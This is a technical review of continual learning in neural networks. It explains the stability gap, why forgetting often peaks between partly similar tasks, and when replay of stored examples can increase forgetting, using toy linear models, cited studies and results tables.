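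Results are more mixed in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on simple balancing problems, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. Each of three tasks transformed the program's readings of the cart and pole in a different way, without losing information. The programs could keep practising every earlier task, but with all four learning algorithms, performance still dropped sharply after at least one switch between tasks. With two of the algorithms, performance on the first task stayed high along the straight line between successive solutions, so training had departed from a good route. With the other two, performance dipped along that line, so any route that avoided a drop would have to curve.

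### Combining the joint loss with gradient projection

GEM and A-GEM change the route by removing the part of an update that conflicts with old tasks, but they apply this correction to the new task's loss alone. Hess and colleagues applied it to the joint loss instead. Their combination of replay and A-GEM works as follows on task t:

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch of new data and g_old on a batch from the buffer.
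2. Combine them as g_joint = (1/t) · g + (1 − 1/t) · g_old.
3. If g_joint · g_old is negative, remove the conflicting part of g_joint.
4. Take a step with the result.

In the two-weight model, combining the two methods works better than using either alone. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the two losses simply added, the error on task A rises to 0.09 under plain replay. With the projection, the error never exceeds 0.04, the value it would end at under A-GEM alone, and training continues to (1, −1).

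Hess and colleagues registered their experiments in advance, and the results were disappointing. Each table cell gives min-ACC, then final average accuracy, both in percent. "Joint" means training on all the data so far.

| Sequence | Replay | Replay + A-GEM | Replay + GEM | Joint | Joint + GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 83.1 / 91.9 | 82.5 / 91.8 | 84.1 / 93.7 | 86.7 / 97.5 | 87.5 / 97.8 |
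| CIFAR-100 categories | 33.2 / 48.6 | 34.0 / 48.6 | 7.2 / 23.9 | 42.9 / 52.4 | 42.2 / 52.6 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes per task | 12.4 / 22.8 | 12.1 / 22.4 | 0.0 / 7.1 | 22.5 / 32.2 | 2.8 / 16.5 |

A-GEM's projection made almost no difference, partly because g_joint already contains g_old. The two conflict only if g · g_old is below −(t − 1) · ‖g_old‖², so by the fifth task the new gradient has to oppose the old one strongly before the projection does anything. GEM's stricter version helped a little on the digits but often wrecked training on photographs, and it took about four times as long as plain replay.

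The size of the gap also depends on the training settings. When Hess and colleagues allowed only one pass over the data, with small batches and a lower learning rate, they saw no clear gap on the photographs, even with ordinary replay. However, De Lange and colleagues found a gap on Split-CIFAR-10 with a single pass.

### A drop without a change of task

The gap can appear without a new task. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, divided image datasets into ten chunks with the same mix of classes in each, so each new chunk was just more of the same kind of data. They tested plain training and replay on three datasets. In five of the six cases, accuracy on held-out images dropped suddenly at the start of each chunk. The exception was plain training on CIFAR-10, where they think general noise hid the drops.

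Lee and Storkey suggest that the network fits each chunk so closely that fresh examples produce a high loss, even though they come from the same source. The high loss leads to large updates, which overwrite some of what the network knew. Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *The Expanding Scope of the Stability Gap*, found the drop in performance even when the data kept the same distribution and the network could also use all the earlier data. A straight path of low loss led to the next solution, but gradient descent didn't follow it.

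Chunking also does lasting harm to accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training on the whole dataset reached 73.7% accuracy. DER++, the replay method that also stores old outputs, reached 63.4% on ten chunks with the same mix of classes and 53.0% on ten tasks with different classes. Half of the drop in accuracy from ordinary training therefore occurred without any change of task. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the share was 47%.

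Averaging the weights saved at the end of each chunk, and using the average only for predictions, recovered part of the lost accuracy. With the smallest chunks, it raised accuracy by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 points on Tiny ImageNet. It also improved replay methods on most sequences of different tasks.

### How much of the drop comes from the output layer?

Accuracy can drop because the network's internal features have got worse, or only because its output layer classifies them poorly. To separate the two causes, Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, classified the same features with both the usual trained output layer and a nearest-mean classifier, which averages the features of each class's examples and gives a new image the label of the closest average.

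The gap here is the largest drop in accuracy during a new task, as a share of the accuracy before that task. With replay of 2,000 stored images and CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the gap was 54% when the output layer made the predictions, 14% when predictions used class averages computed from all the training data so far, and 24% when the averages for old classes used only the stored images. Across four class-incremental sequences, the output layer's gap was two to four times the gap with averages computed from all the data.

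So the features survived much better than you would expect from the accuracy. But training only the new outputs for a few epochs before training the rest of the network did not help.

This finding explains less about Hess and colleagues' experiment, because when Łapacz and colleagues trained on all the data so far, the nearest-mean classifier was only slightly more stable than the output layer. In the other experiments, some of the output layer's share of the instability probably came from replay's bias towards new classes. Łapacz and colleagues also tested only once per epoch, so they could have missed the briefest drops in accuracy.

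### Making the switch gentler

If the trouble is that the new task's gradient takes over at once, an obvious remedy is to introduce it gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, train on

(1 − α) · L_source + α · L_target

where L_source is the previous objective, L_target is the new one, and α rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first part of training. For sequences in which the old tasks still matter, they let the weight of new examples rise from zero to a fixed level below 1, so that replay continues. On Split-CIFAR-10 this made the gap much smaller than an abrupt switch did.

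The two-weight model shows why a low initial weight on the new task's loss helps. With very small steps and equal loss weights, the error on task A peaks at about 0.076. If task B's loss gets a tenth of the total weight, the peak is about 0.006, because A's gradient then balances B's after a smaller movement. Training still ends at (1, −1), but takes roughly twice as long. Raising the weight on B's loss once most of its error has gone would recover some of that time.

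Smoothing requires stored data or some other estimate of the old loss, more computation at the start, and a choice of how long the transition should last. When Patil and colleagues spread the smoothing over each entire task and scored the network only on the current task, it learned that task much worse.

Other methods change the optimiser. Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, temporarily multiply the weights leading into each unit by a larger factor when the network's uncertainty rises. This speeds up learning and, they argue, makes the loss less sensitive to the larger changes. It reduced the gap under joint training but did not eliminate it. *STABLE* (2026) describes an optimiser that strengthens the pull towards the old weights just after a switch, and reports that replacing Adam with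 it substantially improved retention. For networks pre-trained on a large dataset, Harun and Kanan (2024), in *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, report a method that greatly reduces the gap and also saves computation.

### Does the drop matter if performance recovers?

A temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks clearly matters when a model stays in use while it learns. A driving system that loses its ability to recognise pedestrians for 50 updates is dangerous during those updates, whatever its accuracy at the end. De Lange and colleagues add that an attacker who controls some of the incoming data could trigger such drops on purpose. If a developer can keep the old version in service until training finishes, users never experience the drop, and only its lasting effects matter.

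Those effects depend on how well the network can relearn. On Split-MNIST, recovery was worse with smaller replay buffers, which makes sense because the network has to relearn the old tasks from the examples in the buffer. A drop that is harmless with all the old data available can therefore become permanent forgetting with a few hundred examples. Relearning also takes computation that a smoother route might avoid. But the experiments by Hess and colleagues don't establish that a smaller gap generally leads to better final accuracy, since the gap shrank and final accuracy rose together only on the rotated digits.

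Language models show a similar pattern. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, continued training language models on medical text and tested them at regular intervals. The models were learning from the start, getting steadily better at predicting medical text, but their scores on medical tasks fell before they rose. Someone who stopped training early, or tested only early in training, could wrongly conclude that the medical text was harmful.

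## Why is forgetting often worst between partly similar tasks?

Several studies of networks trained with no protection for old tasks have found the most forgetting when the two tasks are partly alike, and less when they are nearly the same or very different. De Lange and colleagues saw a more intuitive pattern with rotated digits, where accuracy on old tasks dropped further when the rotation between tasks was larger.

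The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Training on task A, whose input is (1, 0), leaves the weights at (1, 0), and (1, −1) solves both tasks. Now let task B's input point at any angle θ to task A's, with a target that (1, −1) still matches. The old weights miss that target by sin θ, so training has to correct the output on B by that much. A fraction cos θ of the correction also reaches the output on A. After training on B, the squared error on A is

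sin²θ · cos²θ

At 0° the tasks are the same, so there is nothing to correct. At 90° the correction is large, but none of it affects A. The error on A is 0.03 at both 10° and 80°, and it peaks at 0.25 at 45°, the angle in the original example. Evron and colleagues proved that 45° is also the worst angle for two linear tasks in general.

### Which layers forget, and after which tasks?

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) provides the best-known evidence from deep networks. Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes, gave each task its own output layer, and trained three common types of image network on the tasks in turn. They then scored how similar each layer's activations were before and after training on the second task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The layers near the input barely changed, while those near the output changed a lot.

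Two further tests supported this. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task hardly affected accuracy on that task. After the second task, resetting the highest layers to their values from the end of the first task restored much more of the first task's accuracy than resetting the lowest layers. Replay and EWC reduced forgetting mainly by limiting changes in the higher layers.

The effect of similarity was harder to explain because two experiments seemed to disagree. In one, a network learned to tell apart two animals or two objects, such as a ship and a truck, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less when both pairs were animals or both were objects. In the other, a network learned four classes, two animals and two objects, and then trained on a new pair. It forgot the old animals more when the new pair were animals, and the old objects more when the new pair were objects.

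Ramasesh and colleagues argue that similarity depends on both the images and what the network has learned to distinguish. Training only on ships and trucks doesn't teach a network to represent animals differently from objects, so any new pair of classes produces activations much like the old ones. When the possible new tasks are all this similar to the old one, the slightly less similar task causes more forgetting. A network that has learned all four classes already separates animals from objects, so training on new objects interferes less with what it learned about animals.

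To test this, they added a third label, "other", to the first task for images from unrelated classes. This pushed the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less. They then gradually varied the similarity between tasks by blending each image and label from the first task with one from a dissimilar second task. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

They explain the peak with a simplified network whose features stop changing after the first task, so that only the output weights learn. One training step then changes the score for an old image x by

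Δf(x) = −η · Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

where the sum runs over the new images x′. Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the two images' features, and ∂L/∂f(x′) is large when the network is still wrong about x′. If the features don't overlap, the old scores don't change. If the new task repeats the old one, there is little error left to correct. Forgetting needs both overlap and error, as it does in the two-weight model.

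### Setting the similarity exactly

With real images, an experimenter can only roughly control how similar two tasks are. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, controlled this precisely by generating the tasks from networks. A "teacher" network with fixed random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network is trained to reproduce the labels. Each teacher defines one task, and the experimenter can choose how similar two teachers are.

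In the simplest case, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, so the student has room for both tasks. The student also has separate output weights for each teacher, which keeps the two tasks' answers from being mixed up, a further risk when similar tasks share labels. The similarity V is the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are identical. Lee and colleagues derived equations for the student's error throughout training. These equations become exact as the number of inputs grows, and they closely matched simulations with 10,000 inputs.

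Forgetting was greatest at intermediate V. When the teachers were identical, the error on the old task rose quickly at first, then settled at a fairly low level. This initial rise probably came from the untrained output weights for the second teacher, since nothing else about the task was new.

Partial similarity also reduced plasticity. Students learned the second task faster at first when the teachers were more alike, but only students with nearly perpendicular teachers solved it. The others got stuck, although a student starting from random weights would have learned the task easily.

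Tasks can be alike in their features or in how the output weights combine those features. Sorting digits into odd and even, and then into low and high, could use the same features with different output weights. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but could use the same output weights. To vary the two separately, the researchers simulated much wider networks and recorded forgetting at its peak and at the end of training:

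- **Peak forgetting** was lowest when the teachers had unrelated features and identical output weights. It was highest when the tasks were very similar but not quite the same.
- **Final forgetting** was lowest when the teachers were identical in both respects. It was highest at more moderate levels of overall similarity.

Forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of one kind of similarity when the other was held fixed. For a given total similarity, it was worst when the two kinds were about equal. Similar output weights made forgetting start faster, but both kinds of similarity sped up early learning of the new task about equally.

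### Reusing a hidden unit or starting a new one

Forgetting is often worst between partly similar tasks even when the student has room for both. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, trace this to the student's hidden units. The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that people who only have a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail.

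After the first task, one of the student's two units closely matches the first teacher and the other is almost inactive. What happens next depends on the second teacher:

- If it is perpendicular to the first, training mostly activates the idle unit and leaves the used one nearly intact.
- If it is identical, training keeps using the old unit, which already does the job.
- If it is partly similar, the old unit gives a useful start, so training turns it towards the second teacher and makes up the difference with the idle unit. Turning the old unit damages the first task.

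The equations support each step. Just after the switch, the old unit moved faster and the idle unit more slowly when the teachers were more alike. Relying entirely on the old unit also caused less forgetting as similarity rose. Reuse is therefore common between similar tasks but causes little forgetting. Between dissimilar tasks it would cause much more, but it is rare. At intermediate similarity, reuse is fairly common and causes a fair amount of forgetting, so forgetting is often worst there.

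Lee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks trained on blended images of clothing. They measured each hidden unit's importance as the rise in test error when they switched it off. On the first task, importance was concentrated in one or two units, and the more alike the tasks were, the more the network tended to rely on the same units for the second task. Forgetting was again worst when the tasks were partly similar.

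### When a weight penalty beats replay

This mechanism affects which remedy works best. The same study compared EWC with interleaving, in which the student keeps receiving examples labelled by the first teacher while it learns from the second. Interleaving was far better when the teachers were nearly identical or nearly perpendicular. For a range of similarities in between, a strong EWC penalty kept the old-task error lower than even the highest rate of interleaving did.

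A shortage of old data can't explain this, because the first teacher can label any number of fresh inputs. The penalty has an advantage because it stops the old unit from moving and so pushes training towards the idle one. Interleaving leaves both options open, and training remains caught between them. (Replay can also increase forgetting outright, which is a separate problem.)

The researchers also tried training the student on both tasks from random weights. When the tasks were partly similar, this worked better on both tasks than continuing from the first solution with interleaving, an effect they call "catastrophic slowing". At the two extremes of similarity, starting from the first solution preserved performance on the old task better. Catastrophic slowing may be one reason why continuing to train an old network on old and new data can give disappointing results, although the evidence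 comes from a student with two hidden units.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, tested the explanation by removing the idle unit. If the student's two output weights start equal, both hidden units learn the first task redundantly. Training on the second task then has to change both, however similar the tasks are, and forgetting falls steadily as similarity increases. Even with an idle unit, the peak in forgetting can disappear if the new task's output weights start large and very unequal, which pushes training to reuse the old unit. Experiments on a task built from handwritten digits gave similar results.

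EWC also depends on the idle unit. When both units matter equally to the old task, the penalty protects both or neither, so the student either can't learn the new task or forgets the old one. The peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity is therefore not a general law, because it depends on the starting weights, which experimenters seldom choose with forgetting in mind.

### Why do some studies find a steady rise?

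In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) found that forgetting kept rising as tasks became less alike. They trained small networks on six tasks in turn, with one pass over 2,500 examples of each and no protection against forgetting. They varied how much the last task differed from the first by changing either the share of its CIFAR-100 classes that were different or the share of pixel positions they shuffled in images of digits. The table shows average backward transfer in percentage points.

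| Difference between first and last task | CIFAR-100 | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −22.4 | +0.6 |
| 40% | −23.7 | −4.5 |
| 100% | −26.5 | −5.5 |

On the digits, three levels are too few to rule out a peak between 40% and 100%.

The paper also proves upper limits on forgetting that never fall as the distance between the tasks' best weights grows. These limits don't conflict with the earlier studies, because actual forgetting can rise and then fall while staying below them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their limits can't capture a peak in forgetting.

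Their theory also measures forgetting by how far the weights end up from the old task's best weights, rather than by the error on that task. In the two-weight model, moving from (1, 0) to (1, −1) doesn't increase task A's error, but it counts as forgetting on this measure. The measure therefore doesn't account for one of the main reasons very different tasks can coexist.

Another apparent exception comes from reinforcement learning. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to find a short route across a maze-like graph and then across an altered version of it. On the two smaller graph sizes, average forgetting was high for both very similar and very different pairs of graphs, and lower in between. But the results varied enormously, few pairs were at the extremes, and the effect of similarity wasn't statistically significant. The measure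 also counted any change in route length as forgetting, even an improvement. Most importantly, the program stored its estimates in a table, so it had no hidden units to reuse or leave idle. The study is therefore weak evidence about neural networks.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from what "similar" means. Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, derived an exact formula for a linear student with a single layer of weights. Let o be the share of input dimensions that both tasks use, and q the similarity between the two teachers' weights. If the teachers' weights are on the same scale, the old-task error after thorough training on the new task is proportional to

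o · (1 − q)

| | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| o = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Forgetting rises steadily as the two tasks' inputs become more similar and falls steadily as their targets become more similar, if the other similarity is held fixed. If both similarities increase together, so that o = q, forgetting is zero when the tasks are completely dissimilar or identical and peaks in the middle.

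The CIFAR-100 result probably reflects a change mostly in the targets. All the tasks use photographs, which share features such as edges, so the inputs overlap heavily whichever classes they show. When the last task has the same classes as the first, it also retrains the network on them after the four tasks in between, and each class that differs removes part of that benefit.

Forgetting also depends on the type of model. In the 2021 teacher–student experiments, both tasks drew their inputs from the same distribution, so o was 1. Asanuma and colleagues' formula would predict that forgetting falls steadily as the teachers become more alike. The student instead forgot most when the teachers were partly similar, because its hidden layer could keep dissimilar tasks apart even though they shared an input distribution.

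Spare capacity can have a similar effect even in models without a hidden layer. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied linear models in which the second task is a copy of the first with a fraction α of its input dimensions randomly rotated. They calculated the worst-case average forgetting, rescaled for the size of the data and the solution. For a model with far more weights than it needs to fit the data, this is about α²(1 − α)², which peaks at 0.0625 when half the dimensions are rotated. For a model with just enough weights, it is 2α, which rises steadily to 2 when all the dimensions are rotated.

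A full rotation makes the tasks almost independent in a large model, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. In a tiny model with two dimensions, the same rotation causes the most interference, because two random lines in a plane are on average 45° apart, which is the worst angle.

Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar contrast in nonlinear networks trained on handwritten digits, where they shuffled the pixels inside a central square. In a network with layers of 400 units, forgetting peaked when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image, covering about a third to three-quarters of it. With 20 units per layer, the peak was much weaker, and shuffling the whole image caused about as much forgetting as shuffling part of it.

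However, adding weights does not remove the peak. In the linear model, forgetting at α = 0.5 approaches 0.0625 as the number of weights grows. Ramasesh and colleagues likewise found that forgetting on their two CIFAR-10 tasks barely changed when they varied the number of weights by a factor of about ten.

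## Why does replay sometimes fail when tasks are related?

In the two-weight model, one stored example was enough for replay to preserve task A, because task A had only one example. A real buffer holds a small part of each old task. Training fits the stored examples, but the replay objective doesn't limit the errors on the examples left out.

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting a few old examples can leave the model with more error on the other old examples than it would have without replay. The paper uses the same noiseless linear regression as Evron and colleagues, in which one set of weights solves every task and training projects the weights onto the new task's solutions. With replay, training projects them onto the solutions that also fit the stored examples.

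### How one stored example can do damage

An example with three weights shows the problem. Its numbers are simpler than those in the paper, but the structure is the same. Task A has two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (⅔, ⅓, ⅔). Both have target 0, so weights of zero already solve the task. Task B has one example, with input (0, 0, 1) and target 1.

| Replayed from task A | Final weights | Squared error, first example | Squared error, second example |
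|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.44 |
| First example | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.44 |
| Second example | (−0.8, −0.4, 1) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Both | (0, −2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Training on B alone changes only the third weight, which raises the error on the second example of A and leaves the first unaffected. Replaying the second example removes that error by lowering the other two weights. Gradient descent lowers the first weight twice as much as the second because the first weight's input is twice as large. The first example depends only on the first weight, so its error rises by more than the second example's error falls. Replaying one of the two examples at random would give an average total error of 0.54, compared with 0.44 for training on B alone.

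Changing the old-task weight λ wouldn't help, because training ends at the same weights for any positive λ, as in the two-weight model. Those weights are closer to the joint solution, (0, −2, 1), than the weights reached without replay (a distance of 1.79 rather than 2), but they give a larger error on task A.

Replay can do much more damage in a long sequence of tasks. Suppose the first example appears in all 100 old tasks and the second in only one. Without replay, the average error per old task is 0.0044. Replaying the second example raises it to 0.64. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that replay can keep forgetting constant as the number of tasks, T, grows, when it would otherwise shrink in proportion to 1/T.

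### When the examples are random

That construction depends on a badly chosen example. For its second result, the paper draws each task's examples at random from a fixed set of directions, picks the replayed examples at random, and measures forgetting on fresh examples.

After the first task, the weights can still differ from the shared solution, but only in directions that the old inputs don't use. Suppose there is one such direction. Training on the new task then removes part of this difference. If c is the share of its squared length that remains, the squared error on the old task is proportional to

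c · (1 − c)

The product c(1 − c) is largest at c = ½, which corresponds to the 45° angle that was also worst in the two-weight model. Replay can only lower c. When the tasks are closely related, c starts near 1, so a little replay moves it towards ½ and increases forgetting. In the three-weight example, replaying the second example lowers c from 0.8 to 0.64 and raises c(1 − c) from 0.16 to 0.23. More replay eventually takes c below ½, and forgetting then falls to zero.

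Mahdaviyeh and colleagues prove that replay can increase forgetting in a model with three weights, where the new input lies about 7° outside the plane of the old inputs. Replaying one random example raises expected forgetting by at least 40%, and an exact calculation gives a fourfold rise. They also prove that replay can increase forgetting for some pairs of tasks in larger models. With 1,000 weights, the proof covers buffers of about 10 to 66 examples, although a rough calculation suggests that the increase there is at most about 7%.

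Replay is guaranteed to be harmless in two cases. If there is no forgetting without it, the stored examples have no error to correct, so they change nothing. If the directions that the two tasks leave undetermined are all at least 45° apart, replay cannot increase forgetting on average over the possible solutions. The risk is therefore greatest for tasks that are close but not identical.

### Does it happen in neural networks?

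Mahdaviyeh and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on these linear tasks. As with the linear model, forgetting rose when they replayed a few examples and fell when they replayed more.

They also trained a network on handwritten digits. When it learned to separate 0s from 1s and then 6s from 7s, replay helped with any number of stored images. When it learned to separate 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s, forgetting was higher with two replayed images than with none, and replay helped only with four or more. They suggest that 0s and 6s are harder to tell apart, so the result depends more on which images the buffer happens to hold, but they didn't test this explanation.

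In another experiment, the second task was the first one rotated by 45°, and the buffer held a single image. Replaying an image of a 4 reduced forgetting by about three points on average, while replaying a 5 made almost no difference. In many runs, replaying the 5 increased forgetting.

The setup probably exaggerates the problem. The few replayed images had as much total weight as the whole batch of new ones, and in the 0, 6, 1, 7 experiment the test for the first task used only the outputs for 0 and 6. In the experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, even one stored image per class helped a great deal.

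*Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) gives a reason small buffers can fail in deeper networks too. It finds that a small buffer can keep the old classes separable in the network's internal features, but the output layer needs a much larger buffer. Many different boundaries between classes fit a handful of stored points, and most of them are wrong for the remaining images.

### Mixing old data with new, or revisiting it afterwards

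*Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares two schedules for replay. The usual one mixes old and new data. In the other, revisiting, the model finishes training on the new task and then trains on the stored data of each old task in turn. The paper's model is also linear with spare weights, but each task has its own best weights, w₁ and w₂, and the inputs point in random directions.

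With two tasks, no noise, p weights, n examples per task and M stored examples, their formulas imply that mixing causes more forgetting than revisiting when

(1 + p/(p − n − M − 1)) · ‖w₁ − w₂‖² > (1 − n/p) · ‖w₁‖²

If p is much larger than n + M, mixing does worse once the squared distance between the two tasks' weights exceeds half the squared length of w₁. For weight vectors of equal length, this happens when the angle between them is more than about 41°.

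Mixing is better for similar tasks because it fits all the examples at once, and later training doesn't undo any of that fit. But when the tasks conflict, overlapping inputs need different answers, and fitting them all exactly takes larger changes to the weights. Revisiting avoids this by fitting one task at a time.

The difference in this model is small. With 500 weights, 24 examples per task, 24 stored examples and w₁ and w₂ of length 1, the formulas give these squared distances from w₁ after the second task:

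| | Identical tasks | Perpendicular tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Mixing | 0.861 | 0.962 |
| Revisiting | 0.863 | 0.954 |

Both kinds of replay help much more than the choice between them matters.

For deep networks, Deng and colleagues propose a hybrid that mixes some old tasks with the new data and revisits others afterwards. Before each task, it compares the gradient on the new data with the gradient on each old task's stored data. In their experiments, it revisits the least similar old task afterwards and mixes in the rest. They tested it on image tasks with the task identity given, and in one version they corrupted the images of one task to make it less like the others.

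| Five tasks | Accuracy, mixing | Accuracy, hybrid | Forgetting, mixing | Forgetting, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 9.7 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 61.1 | 63.3 | 13.3 | 9.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one task corrupted | 52.7 | 55.1 | 15.2 | 1.9 |

The accuracy gain grew to 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks. It also grew as more of the training images in the first two tasks were deliberately mislabelled.

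The large falls in forgetting are partly misleading. On the corrupted Tiny ImageNet tasks, forgetting fell by 13.3 points but final accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Together, these figures imply that average accuracy on each task just after learning it was about 65% with mixing and 57% with the hybrid. Training on a dissimilar old task last reduced accuracy on the newest one, so there was less to forget later. The hybrid still had higher final accuracy, but some of its stability came from reduced plasticity. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of choosing the least similar task from the effect of training on any old data last.

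Measured forgetting can also rise while the error on the old task falls. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning*, find that for similar tasks with little noise, forgetting first falls and then rises as replay increases. For identical tasks, their formula gives an old-task error of (1 − r) after the first task and (1 − r)² after the second, where r grows with the number of stored examples. The final error always falls as r rises. Forgetting, the change in error between the two points, rises once r passes ½ only because the first task was learned so well that later training has little left to improve.

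### When the tasks' signals conflict

Linear regression counts any change in an old output as an error. A classifier's answer changes only if the order of its scores changes, so it can tolerate some interference. *Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* (Wan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a two-layer convolutional network. Each input contains noise and a signal, a direction that indicates the label.

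They find that forgetting is harmless when the angle between two tasks' signals is acute or slightly obtuse, and harmful when it is more obtuse. An obtuse angle means that a feature pointing to "yes" in one task points partly to "no" in the other. Suppose the first task's signal is (1, 0), and a linear classifier has weights (1, 0) after learning it. The second task then adds twice its own unit-length signal, which lies at an angle θ to the first. The score for the first signal becomes 1 + 2·cos θ, which stays positive until θ reaches 120°. If replay raised the initial score from 1 to 1.5, the limit would move to about 139°.

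Wan and colleagues prove that replay similarly widens the range of harmless angles in their model. This is consistent with the peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity. At 45°, the second task pushes the first task's score further in the right direction, which would be an error in regression but does no harm here.

### Forgetting with all the old data

All of these failures involve a limited buffer. In *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, Ding, Xu and Ji (2026) remove the limit and train on every past example at each stage. They use a two-layer network, and their inputs also combine a signal with random noise. The network can lower its training loss by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in particular examples, but memorised noise is useless on new examples.

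How well the network learns task k's signal depends on the sum, over all the tasks p so far, of

αₚ³ · A(p, k)

where αₚ is the strength of task p's signal and A(p, k) measures how much the signals of tasks p and k overlap (1 for a task with itself). Suppose three tasks have signal strengths of 1, 2 and 3. Their cubes are 1, 8 and 27, so at an overlap of 0.7, the strongest task adds 18.9 to the weakest one's sum, compared with 1 from the weakest task itself. At an overlap of 0.1, it adds only 2.7.

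If the sum is too small relative to the noise, the network memorises noise and does little better than chance on new examples of task k. This can happen even if it classified them correctly just after learning task k, because later tasks add noise to memorise but may add almost no useful signal. A low replay loss doesn't rule out this kind of forgetting, since the network has memorised the old training examples. The network can also learn a task that it failed to learn at first, if later tasks share that task's signal.

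Task order matters because earlier tasks stay in the training data for longer. In the paper's condition for a lasting failure, the first of three tasks has weight 1, the second ⅔ and the third ⅓. If all the overlaps are 0.3, the weakest task's weighted sum is 5.3 when the tasks run from weakest to strongest and 10 when they run from strongest to weakest.

Ding and colleagues checked this with three synthetic tasks. At an overlap of 0.3, the network learned the weakest signal better than it memorised noise, but only if it trained on the strongest task first. At 0.1, the order made little difference. In another test, with equally weak signals and almost no overlap, the network learned the first task's signal and then lost it, even though it kept training on all of that task's data.

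### How far the results carry over

The four studies use different meanings of "related", so their results don't combine into a single rule.

| Study | Model | How the tasks relate | What the network replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdaviyeh and colleagues | Linear, no noise | One solution fits every task | A few stored examples |
| Deng and colleagues | Linear, noisy labels allowed | Each task has its own best weights | Equal numbers of examples from each old task |
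| Wan and colleagues | Two-layer convolutional network, noisy inputs | Signals meet at an angle | Stored examples |
| Ding and colleagues | Two-layer network, noisy inputs | Signals overlap or are perpendicular, but never conflict | All past data |

The harm that Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found occurs only when old and new inputs are arranged in a particular way. If the inputs point in random directions and the tasks share a solution, Deng and colleagues' formulas show that error on the old task falls steadily with every stored example. That result is slightly optimistic, because the model has not trained on their stored examples before, so replay adds information as well as preserving it. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues' data has no noise, which strengthens their finding because noise can't have caused the harm. But the lack of noise also means that the model is right to fit every stored example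 exactly, which wouldn't be true of mislabelled data.

The other two studies use synthetic signals, which limits how far their results apply. Ding and colleagues assume that the noise never overlaps with any task's signal, that each task has very few examples relative to the input size, and that the signals never conflict. Their theorems show that forgetting can happen with full replay under these conditions, but not how common it is with photographs or text.

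### Choosing and ordering the examples

The most useful check is to test on old examples kept out of the buffer. In every failure described here that involved a small buffer or memorised noise, error on the replayed examples could be low while performance on the rest of the task was poor. Comparing several buffer sizes against training without replay would also show whether the buffer is in the range where replaying a few examples is worse than replaying none.

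Always replaying the examples whose losses have risen most is risky. In the three-weight example, this rule would choose the second example, the only one that causes damage when replayed. *Reliable Replay through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning* (2026) proposes replaying an example more if its neighbours' losses have also risen, because an isolated rise is weaker evidence that the whole region needs replay. Wan and colleagues recommend replaying examples at a moderate angle to a typical member of the class, which avoids both near-duplicates and outliers, and report that this reduced forgetting on real data.

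The examples also need to cover different features in a balanced way. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (Bindra and Panwar, 2026) derives a condition for safe partial replay in deep linear networks. Roughly, replay doesn't disturb the other memories if, across the replayed examples, the features being relearned are uncorrelated with the features those memories use. The second example in the three-weight model breaks this condition because it ties the first two weights together. Replaying a single example usually breaks it, but replaying a varied set may not.

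A larger buffer can also increase error on the newest task. He and colleagues trained a deep network on 20 Tiny ImageNet tasks, and its final error on the last task was 1.01 without replay and 1.27 with a 50% buffer. The pattern was similar earlier in the sequence.

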